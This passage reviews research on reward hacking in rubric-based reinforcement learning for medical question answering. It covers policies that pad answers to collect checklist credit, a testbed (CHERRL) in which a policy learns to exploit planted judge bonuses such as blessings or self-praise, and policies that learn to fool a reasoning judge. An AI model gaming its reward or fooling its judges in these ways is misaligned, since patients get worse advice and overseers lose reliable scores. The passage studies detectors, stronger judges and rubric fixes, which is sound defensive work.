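Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to what the rubrics reward. Criteria that ask for something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria against errors and other faults carried only 8.6%. Listing what an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of criteria against faults that it met fell slightly. Its answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

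As the policy met more of the criteria for a given prompt, its longer answers made more claims and more false ones. The share of false claims apparently did not rise, as it showed almost no relationship with the rubric score. This affects how to read the table, because the instructions base the factual correctness rating on the number of mistakes, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more. An answer that is twice as long will score lower even if each sentence is equally reliable. Under the same instructions, a long list with several mistakes should lose to a short, accurate answer. The judges without the rubric were therefore also following criteria, and these penalized long answers. Counting mistakes is still reasonable, since a patient could act on any one of them.

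The effect was smaller on HealthBench, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The difference between the two results probably comes from the prompts, because the policy trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases. HealthBench's own rubrics are better balanced, with 22.5% of their weight on things to avoid, but the policy didn't train on them.

### Missing criteria or a bad way of adding them up

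*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reproduces this reversal and offers a different explanation. In its main medical experiment, Qwen3-4B was trained on RubricHub's rubrics with the usual weighted-sum reward. Coverage, the model's score on the criteria written for each HealthBench conversation, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. Appropriateness, its score on more general criteria that physicians had agreed on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

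According to the paper, the problem is that the reward is a sum, so points for one item can make up for points lost on another. A correct decision about urgency may earn no more than a reminder to drink water, which is far easier to produce. To test this, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording an answer changed it.

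They then kept the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. In the grouped version, the policy earned points for a group of related criteria only if it met all of them. Their full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit if the answer has a fault such as delaying urgent care.

| Reward in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
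|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Grouped criteria, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating based on the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so the weighted sum seems to cause part of the problem. Shortening the answers alone recovered almost none of it. But every version still scored far below the untrained model, so missing criteria, the explanation Mahmoud and colleagues give, could account for much of the loss. ProRubric still adds its group scores together, and its answers were still three times as long as the untrained model's.

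A single rating based on the whole rubric did as well as ProRubric without any regrouping. Gunjal and colleagues also got their best results with a single rating. The best appropriateness score, 66.3, came from a model that learned by imitating example answers, with no reinforcement learning. Its HealthBench score rose about as much as ProRubric's, but its MedQA accuracy fell from 65.2% to 59.5%. A language model, not a doctor, graded both coverage and appropriateness.

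### Planting a weakness in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows in advance which weaknesses a judge has or when the policy will find them. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes CHERRL, a testbed with a deliberately planted weakness that lets researchers watch this happen. One judge grades the answer against the rubric, and a second checks only for a chosen feature and adds 0.5 to the reward if it is present. An answer with the feature and a rubric score of 0.4 therefore beats one without it that scores 0.8. The testbed records the two judges' scores separately, so researchers can see when the total reward begins to rise without the rubric score.

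They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on a set of instruction-following tasks, with four different features. The policy learned to exploit the feature in six of the eight runs. These are the HealthBench results:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Hacking began | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | never | 47.4 |
| Blessing the reader | step 68 | 43.2 |
| Particular words | step 91 | 44.4 |
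| Praising its own answer | step 460 | 36.1 |

The untrained model scored 42.8. On HealthBench, the policy never exploited the fourth feature, a particular text format, possibly because it rarely used that format before training.

The policy learned a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it. Early in training, the odds of a blessing were about the same in successful and unsuccessful answers (a ratio of 1.02), but the odds of self-praise were much lower in successful ones (0.57). Egashira and colleagues similarly found that a trigger's effect depends on the quality of the answers that contain it. Here, the feature learned last did the most damage, leaving the policy worse than before training. A run that shows no problems for 400 steps may therefore still go wrong.

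Wang and colleagues also built a language-model agent that searches the training log for signs of hacking. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones to identify a possible shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears, and narrows down when it began. The best version detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of when the hacking began were off by an average of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that evaluated each step in isolation missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

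Each of the six test runs contained a single planted feature that the policy exploited, so the comparison doesn't measure the detector's false alarm rate. It also doesn't show whether it would detect something as diffuse as the gradual padding in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs.

### Better judges and earlier stopping

The simplest defence is a stronger judge. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, using one kept wrongly awarded credit low and roughly halved the fall in overall quality on medical prompts. Measured against medical experts' pass-or-fail labels, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro F1 of 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini had 76.3. A fairly small difference in judges' agreement with experts can therefore accompany a large difference in what the policy learns to exploit.

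By the same measure, the panel models scored between 79.7 and 80.9, no better than the strong judge, so they may be wrong in some of the cases where they overrule it. Three models also give less protection than three independent opinions would. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes. They also describe policies trained under judges that reason before giving a verdict. Those policies learned to fool the stronger judge the researchers used to detect hacking.

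Another defence is to stop training before the damage begins. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal called the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. The policy first writes answers with the rubric $C$ in its prompt. A program then computes how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers from the patient's question $x$ alone:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\log \pi(o \mid x) - \log \pi(o \mid x, C)\right]$$

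where $o$ is an answer and the log-probabilities are averages per token. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the policy's ordinary answers are becoming more like those it would write if it could read the rubric.

In the weak-judge medical run, the gap was closest to zero at step 250, the same step at which the panel's score peaked. The training judge's score kept rising to the end, so it didn't show that the panel's score had peaked. But using the gap instead of the training reward to decide when to stop gained little. Across three policy sizes, stopping where the gap was closest to zero came within 0.13 points of the best panel score out of 100, while stopping where the training reward was highest came within 1.81.

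The gap measures how closely the policy follows the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric is bad. In the strong-judge run, the gap kept closing until the end of training, but the panel rated the final answers below the untrained model's.

### Changing the criteria

Adding penalties is an obvious response to rubrics that put too little weight on mistakes. In ConRub-Med, deducting points for wrong statements raised the score and shortened the answers. ProRubric's failure clauses deducted 5.8 points for an unnecessary, risky medical test, whereas the weighted sum had deducted nothing. After training, though, the clauses accounted for only 2.3 points of appropriateness.

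A penalty works only if the grader notices the mistake. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared how well three graders detected different kinds of medical error. They were worst at detecting wrong thresholds, wrong doses, failure to ask for needed information, overconfidence and overgeneralisation. The graders also agreed less on general criteria than on those written for a particular question, so a general penalty for false statements is likely to be unreliable. A penalty for a specific mistake is easier to apply, but someone has to foresee that mistake when writing the rubric.

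Developers can instead write penalties as the mistakes appear. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes this approach in DR Tulu, a model that writes research reports. During training, a program adds negative rules when it detects new forms of hacking. In *RubricArmor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for loopholes before training. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that it is bad, and a third repairs the rubric. On general, non-medical tasks, the repaired rubrics picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals.

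*MetaRubric* revises medical criteria during training. It might change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", so that a remark about regional differences no longer earns credit. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy often fails. With Qwen3-4B, it scored 13.02 on the accuracy part of HealthBench-Hard, compared with 10.56 for ordinary GRPO. But Dr. GRPO, a variant of the training algorithm, reached 13.28 without revising the rubric. Each result comes from a single run, so the scores provide little evidence that the revisions helped.

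Letting models decide whether a rubric revision is an improvement is also risky. *MetaRubric* accepts a new wording only if it brings the judge's verdicts closer to a panel's and passes a separate check that its meaning hasn't changed. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), whose test data include HealthBench, found that clarifying rubrics without human labels made model judges agree more with each other but no more with people.

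Yang and colleagues ignore a random part of each rubric at every training step, without changing the wording, so that no shortcut is rewarded every time. Dropping about half the criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%. The best score during training was nearly the same without dropping (31.2%) as with it (31.5%). Random dropping therefore slows the decline, but stopping training at the best point would have worked about as well.

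### What physicians can check

Physicians could check a judge before training starts. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on a medical reference tool for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, compared five judges' verdicts with 6,853 verdicts from physicians. A judge that always answered "met" would agree with the physicians 77% of the time. The paper therefore looks separately at the criteria that physicians marked as not met, where an overly lenient judge, the kind a policy can exploit, does badly.

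Physicians could also check a sample of newly credited criteria during training. With 100 verdicts per checkpoint, they could estimate the exploitation rate to within about ten percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a rise from 39% to 65%. Disagreements between physicians would add some noise. In *JHealthBench-L*, two physicians who judged the same criteria matched each other with a macro F1 of only 0.756. After reviewers settled their differences, the final labels matched the two physicians at 0.858 and 0.898, so a second physician and a way to resolve disagreements would be worthwhile.

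Checking verdicts wouldn't reveal what a rubric leaves out. To find that, physicians would have to compare whole answers from the trained and untrained models, without seeing the rubric or knowing which model wrote which answer. Mahmoud and colleagues and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* both used language models to make this comparison, so it remains uncertain whether physicians would also prefer the untrained model.
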